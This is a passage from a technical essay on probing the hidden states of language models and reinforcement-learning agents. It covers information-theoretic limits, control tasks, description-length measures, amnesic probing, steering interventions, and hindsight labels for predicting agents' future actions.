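Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly for a large network, but a probe gives an upper limit on it. The probe's average penalty, with logarithms to base 2, can't be lower than H(T | R) except by chance in a finite test set. Subtracting the penalty from H(T) therefore gives the minimum information about T that the representation must contain. A lower penalty gives a tighter limit, so on this view researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

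Pimentel and colleagues then show that this aim makes the result rather uninteresting. A language network computes its representation R from the sentence S, so by the data processing inequality I(T; R) can't exceed I(T; S). If no two sentences have exactly the same representation, S can in principle be recovered from R, and the two quantities are equal. A perfect probe would then do as well on the raw sentence as on R, so we would learn something about language from it but nothing about the network.

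The same inequality applies to an agent, whose hidden state is computed from its history of observations and actions:

I(T; h_t) ≤ I(T; history up to t)

A trained agent's hidden state holds no more information about the game than the history does, even if the agent has learned, say, the layout of a map over thousands of earlier games. This is because the inequality compares the best possible decoders, and the best decoder of the history could have the map built in. What the agent learned in training can therefore only make decoding easier.

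The equality is less plausible for agents. It doesn't account for the limited precision of computer numbers, as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge. A recurrent agent also has to fit thousands of observations into a list of fixed length, so in practice it loses some of what it has seen. The football agents probably lost information about fallen opponents in this way. A high score on a recurrent agent therefore shows that the agent has kept the information in a form the probe can use.

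Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show how far real probes are from perfect ones. They compared BERT, a language network that represents a word differently depending on its sentence, with fastText, which represents a word the same way in every sentence. In English, a word's part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the probes left 0.23 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Turkish, they left 0.36 bits with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText, which would mean that BERT's representation contained less information about the part of speech. In theory this is impossible, because BERT's representation also determines which word it is, and fastText's depends only on the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to limited data, even though they trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. So even these powerful probes partly measured how easy it was to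 learn to extract the information.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The best solution to one is a lookup table, so preferring selective probes means preferring probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves plenty of memorising. They propose instead using control functions, which remove something from the representation, such as the effect of the surrounding sentence, so that the researcher can measure how much information about the target is lost. The choice between the two methods may matter less in practice than they suggest. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, found the two criteria almost equivalent in theory and in experiments.

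### Measuring ease of access in bits

If a probe measures how accessible information is, researchers need a way to quantify accessibility. Pimentel and colleagues left this to future work, but *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) had proposed a measure shortly before. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the hidden states predict the labels well, she can send a short message. But Bob also needs the probe that makes the predictions, so the bits needed to convey it count toward the message's length.

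In the version that is easier to implement, called the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a first block of labels without compression, and both of them fit the same probe to it. She uses that probe to compress the next block, then both refit the probe on everything sent so far, and so on. With K possible labels, t₁ labels in the first block and S blocks in all, the total length is

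L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | their hidden states), summed over i from 1 to S − 1

where p_i is the probe fitted to the first i blocks.

In an invented example, 4,000 yes-or-no labels are split into blocks of 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000. The first block takes 1,000 bits to encode. The probe fitted to it gives every true label in the second block a probability of 0.9, which takes 0.152 bits per label. The refitted probe gives 0.95 in the third block, which takes 0.074 bits per label. The total is 1,000 + 152 + 148 = 1,300 bits. With another hidden state, the probe gives only 0.6 in the second block but also reaches 0.95 in the third, so the total is 1,000 + 737 + 148 = 1,885 bits. Both probes reach the same final probability, but the target is harder to learn from the second hidden state.

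Voita and Titov tried this on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's word representations, before any context is added, a nonlinear probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7). Description length was shorter for the real tags (173,000 bits) than for the random ones (302,000), as it should be. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. They also compared a trained ELMo with one whose recurrent layers had random weights. Accuracy on part of speech differed by only about two points (97.8 against 95.7), but the random version needed about 50 per cent more bits (294,000 against 192,000).

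In a second version, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, and the message gets longer the more precision they need. Training then removes units that would lengthen the message more than they shorten it. A probe that began with two hidden layers of 1,000 units ended with 55 and 35 for the real tags on ELMo's first recurrent layer, and with 272 and 260 for the random tags. This difference is good evidence that the network organises words by part of speech, which near-perfect accuracy alone could not establish.

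Belinkov points out that description length still depends on the probe, the network and the data. It also doesn't show whether the inputs were just as easy to use, so the description length for an agent's hidden state still needs to be compared with that of an observation baseline. The blocks should consist of whole games. If a boundary falls in the middle of a game, the next block begins with near-copies of frames the probe was just trained on, which artificially shortens the message.

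### Frames that resemble one another

An agent's successive hidden states are much more alike than successive words in a text, so accidental patterns are common. Statisticians have known about this problem since at least 1926, when Udny Yule wrote about "nonsense correlations" between time series. Two unrelated quantities can appear strongly correlated if both change slowly, because each spends long periods above or below its average and some of those periods will coincide.

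A standard approximation shows the size of the effect. If two unrelated series have correlations of ρ₁ and ρ₂ between one step and the next, and these fade geometrically over longer gaps, then n steps are worth only about

n · (1 − ρ₁ρ₂) / (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

independent observations for judging whether the series are related. With both correlations at 0.99, the 4,500 steps of a Capture the Flag game are worth about 45. Chance correlations between a label and one number in the hidden state then have a typical size of 0.15 instead of 0.015. In a hidden state of several hundred numbers, a few may well reach 0.4 by luck in any one game.

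Testing on other games removes most of this luck, because an accidental match in one game will not usually recur in another. Near-identical neighbours, which may have raised the football probes' scores, are another reason to split data by episode. Error bars should also treat whole games as the unit and allow for how the fitted probe would vary with the sample. In Braun's simulations, a test that resampled the items but kept the fitted probe fixed gave false positives up to 9 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a test that refitted the probe each time.

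Splitting by episode doesn't remove trends that all games share. The number of flags captured so far can only rise. If the hidden state also drifts steadily during a game, a probe can use the drift to estimate the number of captures in a new game, even if the agent has kept no count. A simple check is to fit a second probe on elapsed game time alone. If it does equally well, the first probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the hidden state contains anything about captures beyond what elapsed time predicts.

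*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, recommends reporting control tasks in every probing study and describes them as random labels assigned to inputs. For an agent, the obvious method of shuffling the labels frame by frame makes a poor control. A label drawn separately for each frame has no pattern that could carry over to a new game, so even a probe with an enormous capacity to memorise would do no better on the test than always guessing the most common answer. Subtracting its score would repeat the majority-class correction without measuring anything about the probe.

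Shuffling labels also hides leaks between the fitting and test sets. If a researcher splits frames at random, a test frame usually has the same real label as its neighbours in the fitting set, which raises the probe's score. Shuffling removes this match between neighbours, so the leak doesn't raise the control's score. The gap between the two scores widens, and the inflated result looks more convincing.

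A better control keeps each game's sequence of labels intact but attaches it to the hidden states of another game. The labels then change as slowly as before and keep any shared trend, but no longer match what happened in the game. If a probe still does better on new games than always guessing the most common answer, it is probably using the trend. To measure memorising, the researcher could give every room on the map a random yes or no that stays the same in all games. This is closer to Hewitt and Liang's design, because a probe can succeed only by identifying the room and remembering its label. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks beyond properties of single words. Agents have no natural equivalent of a word, so the researcher has to decide what the probe might be memorising and design the control to test for that.

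### What the agent happens to do

The agent's behaviour can make two targets almost interchangeable. Suppose an agent holds the flag in 100 of 1,000 moments and is running towards its base in 90 of those. It also runs towards its base in 45 of the 900 moments without the flag. A probe that only detects running towards the base would be right about the flag in 945 moments, which is 94.5 per cent accuracy and 45 per cent of the available gain, even though the hidden state might contain nothing about the flag. An episode split would not reveal the problem, because the agent behaves the same way in every game. Barez and colleagues mention a similar case in language, where a probe for part of speech may really be detecting how frequent a word is.

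To show that the probe doesn't detect the flag, the researcher can score it only on the 135 moments when the agent is running home. The probe predicts "yes" for all of them and is right in 90, which is no better than always guessing the most common answer. A probe that detects the flag would do better. If running home and having the flag always occur together in ordinary play, the researcher has to create cases where they don't, for example by removing the flag in the game engine.

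A probe's accuracy is also hard to interpret when the agent visits few kinds of state. If an agent always leaves its base by the same corridor at the same speed, its position depends only on the time since it set out, so a probe for its position on the map could be almost perfect. The agent need not represent the rest of the map, and the recorded games could not be used to test whether it does. An agent that explores more might represent far more of the map, but its probe could still be less accurate, because it has to distinguish more places.

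To compare two agents fairly, a researcher can feed the same recorded histories through both networks, much as Anand and colleagues tested all their encoders on the same pictures. She can also fit a probe on ordinary games and test it on games that start in unusual places. With either method, though, an agent may enter hidden states that never occur in its own play, because it receives another agent's history or starts where it never goes. If the probe then fails, the agent may lack a general map, or the probe may not transfer to unfamiliar states.

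### Why a low score is weak evidence of ignorance

Researchers have sometimes taken a probe's low score to mean that the network doesn't represent the target. Belinkov quotes several examples, and Barez and colleagues list this inference among the inappropriate uses of probing. The information may be in a part of the network that the researcher didn't record, such as the Capture the Flag agent's separate memory store. The probe may also have seen too few examples of a rare event, or the network may hold the information in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

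In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) built an example of the last case by training a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, to do division in arithmetic that wraps around at 97. Transformers usually produce their answers through a linear final layer, but this one ended in a small nonlinear network. The system got about 95 per cent of new problems right, while a linear probe for the answer, reading the same hidden states as that nonlinear network, got only about 20 per cent. Relying on the probe would therefore have badly underestimated what the system could do. In some repeats, training arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in all of those runs and no others. So the same design and task can lead to a high or low probe score depending on the random start of training.

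A low score is more informative if the researcher can show that the method would have detected the information had it been there. She could check that the same kind of probe, with equally few positive examples, finds other information that the agent certainly has. She could also add an artificial signal to the hidden states and see how weak it can be before the probe misses it. Braun did something similar with simulated data and found that the method would detect a difference of one to two points of accuracy about 80 per cent of the time, but tests on real networks revealed variation that the simulations lacked.

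### Linear or nonlinear probes?

One reason to use linear probes is that, in the control-task experiments, they matched the nonlinear probes on part of speech with much less capacity to memorise. They are also easier to interpret, because a linear probe finds a direction in the hidden state that any later layer computing weighted sums could also use.

Several parts of a transformer, including the usual final layer, read the hidden state through linear maps. Saurez and colleagues prove that any feature read this way must lie in a part of the space that stays the same across contexts, which would explain why linear probes work so often. But the theorem covers only features that a linear map can recover, and it doesn't show how many of the network's features are of this kind. A recurrent agent usually passes its weighted sums through nonlinear functions when it updates its hidden state, so it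 could use facts that no linear probe would find.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) examined a related technique, which matches a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm. They showed that a complex enough matching function can make even a randomly initialised network appear to carry out the algorithm. Barez and colleagues cite this result as a warning about nonlinear probes, which might likewise construct a target from unrelated features or, with a small test set, from noise.

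The argument against relying on linear probes is that they miss information. On Hewitt and Liang's grammatical task, with every probe tuned for selectivity, a nonlinear probe with two hidden layers was 92.8 per cent accurate, compared with 91.0 per cent for a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. However, a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer was only 90.5 per cent accurate. On Li and colleagues' question of whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the nonlinear probe recovered 40 per cent of the available gain and the linear probe 13 per cent. On the reset GPT-2, neither probe did better than always giving the most common answer, so the nonlinear probe had not just learned the task from what an untrained network provides. On Pimentel and colleagues' view, a weak probe also increases the risk of misjudging what a representation contains.

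The two sides are partly answering different questions. A researcher who wants to know whether an agent has kept any information about an opponent it saw ten seconds ago needs a strong probe, along with an untrained network and a suitable control to check what the probe does by itself. She needs a weak probe to find out whether that information is in a simple form. Belinkov describes a proposal, also from Pimentel and colleagues, to report accuracy for a range of probes from simple to complex. This seems the best default for agents. A target that a linear probe can read from a few dozen games is clearly more accessible than one that requires a large nonlinear probe and thousands of games, even if both probes reach 95 per cent accuracy.

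## Does the agent use the information a probe can read?

A probe can accurately read a fact that never affects what the agent does. Researchers can test for this by training a network on a task where the fact is useless and checking whether a probe still finds it, or by changing a trained network's internal representation of the fact and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes.

### Information the task does not need

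Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, took the first approach. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Tense can matter here, since "she lives in Paris" does not follow from "she lived in Paris". To make tense useless, they trained one set of networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 in all. They trained a second set on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. Then they froze all the networks and fitted a small nonlinear probe to tell past from present in other sentences, where guessing would be right half the time.

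For a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over the sentence, the probe was 82.9 per cent accurate when the network was trained on mixed tenses and 82.8 per cent when it was trained on the past tense alone. For the three other designs, the two accuracies differed by at most two points. Ravichander and colleagues got similar results when they made it useless to know whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

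Much of this information came from the networks' initial word representations, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. When the networks started with random word representations instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to about 63 per cent, which was still above chance and about the same whether or not the task needed tense. In an artificial task where only the first letter of a string mattered, the researchers inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. A probe could still tell whether a string contained a c with accuracy considerably above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this useless information.

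These results show that high probe accuracy doesn't imply that the task requires the information, but they don't quite show that the networks ignored it. A network trained only on the past tense might still respond differently to a sentence in the present tense, and Ravichander and colleagues didn't test this. Their tense filter was also imperfect, since it agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 89 per cent of the time. Researchers have to intervene to find out whether a particular network uses a fact.

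### Removing a fact

One intervention deletes the fact from the hidden state. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that a network that uses a property should perform worse without it. They first fit an ordinary linear probe with weights w, and then subtract the part of each hidden state that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

With the weights from the earlier flag example, w = (2, −1), the hidden state (1.5, 0.5) becomes (0.5, 1.0), and (0.2, 1.0) becomes (0.44, 0.88). Both new states have w·h′ = 0. Before this change, the probe gave probabilities of 88 and 25 per cent that the agent had the flag. It now gives 38 per cent for both.

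The fact may still be readable along another direction, so the researchers fit a new probe to the cleaned states, subtract its direction too, and repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always giving the most common answer. Finally, they feed the cleaned states into the rest of the network and measure its performance.

Elazar and colleagues tried this on BERT, the language network from the information-theoretic experiments. In the main test, BERT could see the word it had to output and was right 94.1 per cent of the time. After they removed information about the part of speech, in 12 broad classes such as noun and verb, accuracy fell to 61.9 per cent. But this took 264 directions out of a hidden state of 768 numbers, and such a large deletion might reduce accuracy whatever information it removed. So they also removed 264 random directions, which reduced accuracy only to 89.7 per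 cent. The difference of 28 points is evidence that BERT uses the part of speech, or something closely tied to it.

The result for phrase boundaries was different. A linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1 per cent accuracy, against 59.3 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. After the researchers removed this information from BERT's last layer, BERT predicted words with 94.2 per cent accuracy, marginally higher than before. So the last layer contained the information, but BERT didn't need it there to predict the word. When the researchers hid the words and removed the information from some middle layers, however, accuracy fell slightly. A finding that a network doesn't use some information therefore applies only to the place where the researchers removed it.

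Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and the harm done by removing it. Six properties are too few to rule out a substantial correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that a probe can score well on a property whose removal has no measurable effect.

### When removal damages something else

Repeated removal takes out many directions, some of which may carry other information. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the correct labels back and retraining the final step. For the broad parts of speech, accuracy recovered fully. For grammatical relations, where they had removed 738 directions, it recovered only to 73.8 per cent, so they must have deleted other information too.

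Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests and compared the original method with two that remove fewer directions from the hidden state. For each class, mean projection removes the direction that points from the average hidden state of the other classes to the average for that class. LEACE is mathematically guaranteed to leave no linear information about the property. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent after each removal. The intact network's accuracy is 94.1 per cent.

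| Property | Method | Property removed | Equally many random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | Repeated removal | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| | Mean projection | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| | LEACE | 90.2 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | Repeated removal | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| | Mean projection | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| | LEACE | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Grammatical relation | Repeated removal | 8.7 | 4.7 |
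| | Mean projection | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| | LEACE | 86.8 | 93.7 |

In two of the three tests, repeated removal did less harm than random removal, so it gives no evidence that BERT uses those properties. The gentler methods do give evidence that it does, but they suggest much smaller effects. For the 45 detailed parts of speech, Elazar and colleagues reported a drop of 82 points, while Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found drops of 29 and 23 points with the gentler methods. Most of the original drop probably came from damage to other information.

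Removal can also be incomplete. All three methods target linear information, so a network could still use the same fact in a nonlinear form. Later layers can also rebuild information that was removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed the part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. A recurrent agent may also recover the information from new observations. If a researcher deletes the flag status once, the next picture of the display may restore it, so she would have to repeat the deletion at every step.

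### Shifting the hidden state

Instead of deleting a fact, a researcher can try to change it, for example by pushing the hidden state along w when the agent has no flag:

h′ = h + α · w / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, and α sets how far to move. In the flag example, a shift of α = 0.98 moves the state from (0.2, 1.0) to (1.08, 0.56) and raises the probe's probability from 25 to 75 per cent. If the agent uses this direction to register the flag, it should now tend to turn for home. The researcher should write down this prediction beforehand, so that she doesn't count just any change in behaviour as a success. Bush and colleagues intervened on an agent's hidden state as part of their test for planning in the puzzle game Sokoban.

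Shifting the hidden state by the same amount in a random direction shows how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone. If the agent turns for home in 40 per cent of cases after a shift along w and in 35 per cent after random shifts of equal length, only the 5-point difference is evidence about the flag. This comparison may still be too easy to pass, because a random direction in a large hidden state often has little to do with anything the network computes, while the probe's direction follows differences that occur in actual play. A stricter control would be the direction for another fact the agent tracks but that shouldn't affect this action, such as the time left in the game.

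A successful shift can also be misleading about which fact the agent uses. In the earlier example of an agent that nearly always runs home when it has the flag, the probe's direction may represent running home. Pushing the hidden state that way would make the agent run home, as predicted, even if nothing in the hidden state represented the flag. A failed shift doesn't prove that the agent ignores the fact, because the best direction for predicting a fact may not be the one the network uses, especially if the hidden state stores the fact in several places.

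The shifted hidden state may also be one that the network never produces in play, in which case the network's behaviour may show little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention move hidden states away from their natural distribution, and notes that some published experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15. Replacing a feature's value with a realistic one from another moment doesn't always solve the problem, because its combination with the rest of the hidden state may still be unnatural. Some departures are harmless and others are what the paper calls pernicious, depending on how the network responds to the altered state.

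Suppose an agent's hidden states for the direction it is facing lie on a circle. A straight line from "north" to "south" passes through the centre, where no natural state lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares shifting states in a straight line with shifting them along the curved surface on which natural states lie. On the circle, the curved path would go through "east" or "west". Following the surface keeps the states realistic, but the researcher first has to estimate the surface from recorded data.

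### A game whose true state is always known

*When Does Reward Teach State?* combines probes and interventions in tasks simple enough that the experimenter knows the correct answer at every step. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it receives symbols. In the parity task, the state is "even" or "odd", matching the number of 1s so far. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability one half, and otherwise the environment draws it at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and it earns one point if the machine ends in an accepting state, which for parity is "even". The main agents are recurrent networks with hidden states of 128 numbers.

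Knowing the machine also makes it possible to calculate the best possible play. If the machine is in state q with r steps left, the highest achievable chance of success is

V(q, r) = ½ · max_a V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + ½ · mean_a V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

Here δ(q, a) is the state that follows q after symbol a, and V(q, 0) is 1 if q is accepting and 0 otherwise. In parity, an agent that tracks the state always wins when it chooses the last symbol and wins half the time otherwise, so the optimum is 0.75. The study reports all rewards as fractions of the optimum, so random play, which succeeds half the time, scores 0.67.

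The full history of visible symbols always determines the state, so the probe tests whether the agent has computed the state and kept it. *When Does Reward Teach State?* also trained the same kind of network directly on the correct states. That network predicted them perfectly, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. So if a probe finds no state in an agent trained on reward, this isn't because the network is too small to hold it.

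With a weak training algorithm, A2C, agents did no better than random play on parity, and a linear probe for the state was only one or two points more accurate than always giving the most common answer. A stronger algorithm, PPO, raised both the reward (to about 0.80) and the probe's advantage (to between 13 and 20 points). But in a task where the sequence had to end with 1000, the probe beat the most common answer by 62 points, while the agent reached only 0.41 of the optimum. In a task based on the check digit in product barcodes, the agent's reward was also very poor, but the probe's advantage was only 3 points. A researcher who saw only the rewards couldn't tell which of these two agents had tracked the state.

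A larger test used 153 randomly generated automata. In 103 of them, no symbol ever sends two different states to the same next state, so no information about the earlier state is lost and the agent has to keep a running count. The study counted the state as recovered if the probe achieved at least half of the possible gain over always giving the most common answer. The probe failed to recover the state in 86 of these 103 automata and in 20 of the other 50. A nonlinear probe still failed in 103 of those 106 cases.

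The researcher fitted and tested these on-policy probes on the agent's own play, which may favour a few of the machine's states. The researcher therefore also ran off-policy probes, feeding sequences of random symbols through the same frozen networks. Failures rose from 106 to 112, as ten agents that had passed on their own play now failed and four that had failed now passed. In a task that requires the remainder of a number after division by 5, the probe's share of the available gain fell from 48 to 26 per cent. For some agents, the on-policy probe score therefore depended considerably on how they played.

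The study also lists a control-task check as one of its safeguards against probes that learn the answer themselves. But it reports selectivity figures only for a preliminary version with language models, so those figures can't directly support the main results.

The intervention pushed the hidden state from one decoded machine state towards another to test whether the agent's preferred action would change as the automaton's rules imply. In parity, an agent about to choose the last symbol should pick 0 if the state is even and 1 if it is odd, so a push from "even" to "odd" should change its choice. In seven agents, the action changed as expected in 32 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for random directions of equal length. This is good evidence that those agents used the state. However, all seven were also taught the true state by an auxiliary training signal, so the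 results don't show what an agent learns from reward alone.

The results for agents trained only on reward were mixed. On a task where the sequence had to end with 101, the study tested five agents that differed only in the random start of their training. The predicted change occurred in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for random directions. Three agents were above the random level and two were not, although the state was easy to decode. The two failures don't prove that those agents ignored the state, since they may have read it along another direction. A researcher who tested only one agent could have concluded either that such agents use the state or that they don't.

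### World models in Breakout and Pong

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) used similar methods on two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, which learn to predict the next pictures of a game from earlier pictures and actions. An agent can practise inside such a simulation instead of the real game. The world models don't choose actions, so finding the ball's position in one doesn't show that any agent knows or uses it.

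Zhang took 10,000 frames each from the Atari games Breakout and Pong and read the correct positions and scores from the console's memory, as Anand and colleagues had done. The probes had to predict quantities, and Zhang measured their accuracy by R², the share of a quantity's variation that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0. These are the results for Breakout, taking the best layer of each model:

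| Quantity | Linear, raw pixels | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and score are not evidence that training helped, because a probe on the raw pixels does just as well. For the ball's position, the pixel probe scored −1.31, far worse than guessing the average, which suggests that it fitted noise. Even with shuffled labels, where a well-regularized probe would score close to 0, the scores were around −0.5. The gap between −1.31 and the world model's 0.85 therefore probably exaggerates how much the world model made the ball easier to find. In IRIS, the part that first compresses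 the picture already reaches 0.83 for the ball, and the prediction network after it adds only 0.02.

Zhang concludes that both models represent the game in an approximately linear form. This is fair for most of the quantities. In Pong, for example, linear probes of the ball's position scored 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. The conclusion holds less well for the ball in Breakout, where using a nonlinear probe raised the score from 0.85 to 0.91, which removes 40 per cent of the linear probe's remaining error. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, the nonlinear probe scored 0.91 and the linear one scored −0.27.

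Zhang shifted the hidden states in one middle layer of IRIS along the probes' directions while the model predicted Breakout. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses the representations. But larger shifts in almost any direction would probably have larger effects, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measure used, KL divergence (which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical), also shows only how much the predictions changed, not how. A better test would push the ball's decoded position to the right and check whether the ball appears further right in the predicted picture.

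### Do probe scores predict playing strength?

If agents generally use the information probes can read, agents with better probe scores should play better. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this on nine Atari games in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained image encoders in nine ways, without showing them any rewards, and froze them. One linear probe used an encoder's output to predict whether the current moment brought a reward, and another used it to predict an expert agent's action. Separately, they trained new game-playing agents on top of each frozen encoder, ten times per game, and compared their scores with human scores.

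The encoders with better reward probes produced better players. The weakest had an average F1 of 52.7 per cent and led to agents at 0.24 of the human level, while the strongest had 70.3 per cent and led to agents at 0.96. The rank correlation over the nine encoders was 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings. For the probe of expert actions it was only 0.39. The relationship was also much less reliable within single games, and was statistically significant in only three of the nine.

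Probes for facts about the game, like those of Anand and colleagues, may be less useful for predicting playing strength. On the four games where Zhang and colleagues could compare them, the average score of such probes had a rank correlation of 0.53 with playing strength, compared with 0.78 for the reward probe. With so few encoders, this difference may be due to chance. But it would make sense for the reward probe to do better, because an agent has to learn which situations bring reward but may not need to know every object's position.

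The study makes a good case for using probes to choose an encoder, since each probe takes ten minutes and each training run takes 8 to 12 hours. It gives less evidence about whether a trained agent uses a particular fact. The researchers probed the encoders before any agent had learned to play with them, so the scores measure what information was available to the agents. The correlation between future probes and Elo among the football agents did come from trained agents, but the stronger ones may simply have had more predictable games.

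The hidden-automaton study provides a later test with finished agents on 153 random automata. The agents recovered the state in 47 of them and reached at least 85 per cent of the optimum in 26 of those 47, but in only 2 of the other 106. On these tasks, agents therefore rarely played well without a decodable state, though having one did not ensure good play. Even the 26 successes may not all come from using the state, because an automaton that is easy to learn could raise both the probe's score and the reward.

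## Why can the future not be labelled like the present?

A linear probe needs a label for the moment when the researcher records the hidden state. A target is latent if she can't record its true value at that moment, which can happen for three reasons. The target may be an event that hasn't happened yet, such as a capture twenty seconds from now. It may be an intention of the agent, which no variable in the game engine stores. Or it may be a present fact that she can't observe.

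Later play shows whether the capture happened, but it may never reveal the unobserved fact. It gives only indirect evidence of an intention, because an agent can fail to reach a place it was heading for.

The same fact can be latent for one observer and not for another. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. In a video game, the researcher can usually observe more than the agent because she can read the engine's memory, but outside games the agent may observe more.

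### Writing the labels afterwards

Once the researcher has the recording, she can label earlier moments with what happened later. Jaderberg and colleagues used such hindsight labels for the next 20 frames. In the invented recording below, the target is whether the agent will capture a flag within 20 seconds.

| Time | What is happening | What follows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 s | Agent approaches the opponents' base | Capture at 118 s | 0 |
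| 100 s | Agent picks up the flag | Capture at 118 s | 1 |
| 190 s | Agent carries a second flag home | An opponent tags it at 196 s | 0 |
| 290 s | Agent carries a third flag home | Recording stops at 295 s | Unknown |

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define this kind of target as a probability:

P(the event occurs at one of the steps t + 1, …, t + L | s_t, a_t)

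Here s_t is the state of the game, a_t is the action the agent just chose, and L is the number of steps to look ahead. Chung and colleagues tested agents in Sokoban by painting a random empty square blue and asking whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. One decoder received only the state and the action, and another also received numbers from inside the agent. For DRC and IMPALA, two agents with no built-in search procedure, the extra numbers moderately improved predictions of the next five actions, but not of whether the agent would stand on the blue square. The square had no effect on reward, so Chung and colleagues think the agents may have left it out of their representations, in which case even perfect labels could not make up for the missing information.

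Hindsight labels also depend on the players. If the agent trains further or meets stronger opponents, the same situation may lead to a capture less often, and a decoder fitted to the old games will predict captures too often. Chung and colleagues avoided part of this problem by freezing each agent before recording it. Raiman and colleagues worried that a collection of saved games would generalise poorly to OpenAI Five and might not show how the agent reconsiders its plans.

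### When the recording stops

At 290 seconds in the example, the label is unknown because a capture might have followed at 298 seconds. If the game itself had ended at 295 seconds, the correct label would be 0. Treating unknown labels as 0 makes captures look too rare. Dropping only the unknown labels makes captures look too common, because near the end of the recording only the moments followed by a capture stay in the data. The researcher should leave out every moment in the last 20 seconds of the recording, whatever its label.

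A researcher with complete games loses little data by discarding the moments that have too little recorded play after them to be labelled. This would not have worked for OpenAI Five. Its games lasted 40 minutes on average, and its training system processed 34-second slices without waiting for a game to finish. If the target is whether a tower will fall within 60 seconds, no moment in a slice has 60 seconds of recorded play after it, so the researcher would have to discard every moment.

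Suppose a tower falls within 60 seconds after half of all moments, and the chance of a fall is the same in every second. If the researcher labels a moment 1 only when the tower falls before the slice ends, only 17 per cent of moments get a 1, instead of 50 per cent. Raiman and colleagues therefore used the decoder's own prediction at the end of each slice in place of the events after the slice.

### What happened and what the agent intended

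The label at 190 seconds is 0 because an opponent tagged the agent. This is correct if the target is the capture, but probably wrong if it is the agent's intention, since the agent seems to have been taking the flag home.

One of Chung and colleagues' experiments would produce many such cases, because it made Sokoban less predictable by replacing the agent's action with no action 25 per cent of the time. An agent that sets out for a square five moves away would have only a 24 per cent chance (0.75⁵) of arriving within five steps, since all five actions must go through. The hindsight label would be 0 in the other 76 per cent of cases, even if the agent tried to reach the square every time.

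Some agents produce something like a record of their intentions. Before each action, MuZero searches possible futures in a learned model of the game, and a researcher can read off the sequence it explored most. An ordinary recurrent agent has no such sequence. Given MuZero's sequence, Chung and colleagues' decoder predicted all of the next five actions correctly 87 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when given only the state and current action. But MuZero searches again at every step and may choose differently, so even an explicit plan isn't a reliable label for what the agent will do.

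If the researcher can restart the game from a saved moment, she can return to 190 seconds, remove the opponent who made the tag, and see whether the agent brings the flag home. This works best if the agent hadn't yet noticed the opponent, since otherwise it may already have been reacting to them. The result is better evidence of what the agent intended than the original outcome, although habit could still explain it.

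### The ceiling set by chance

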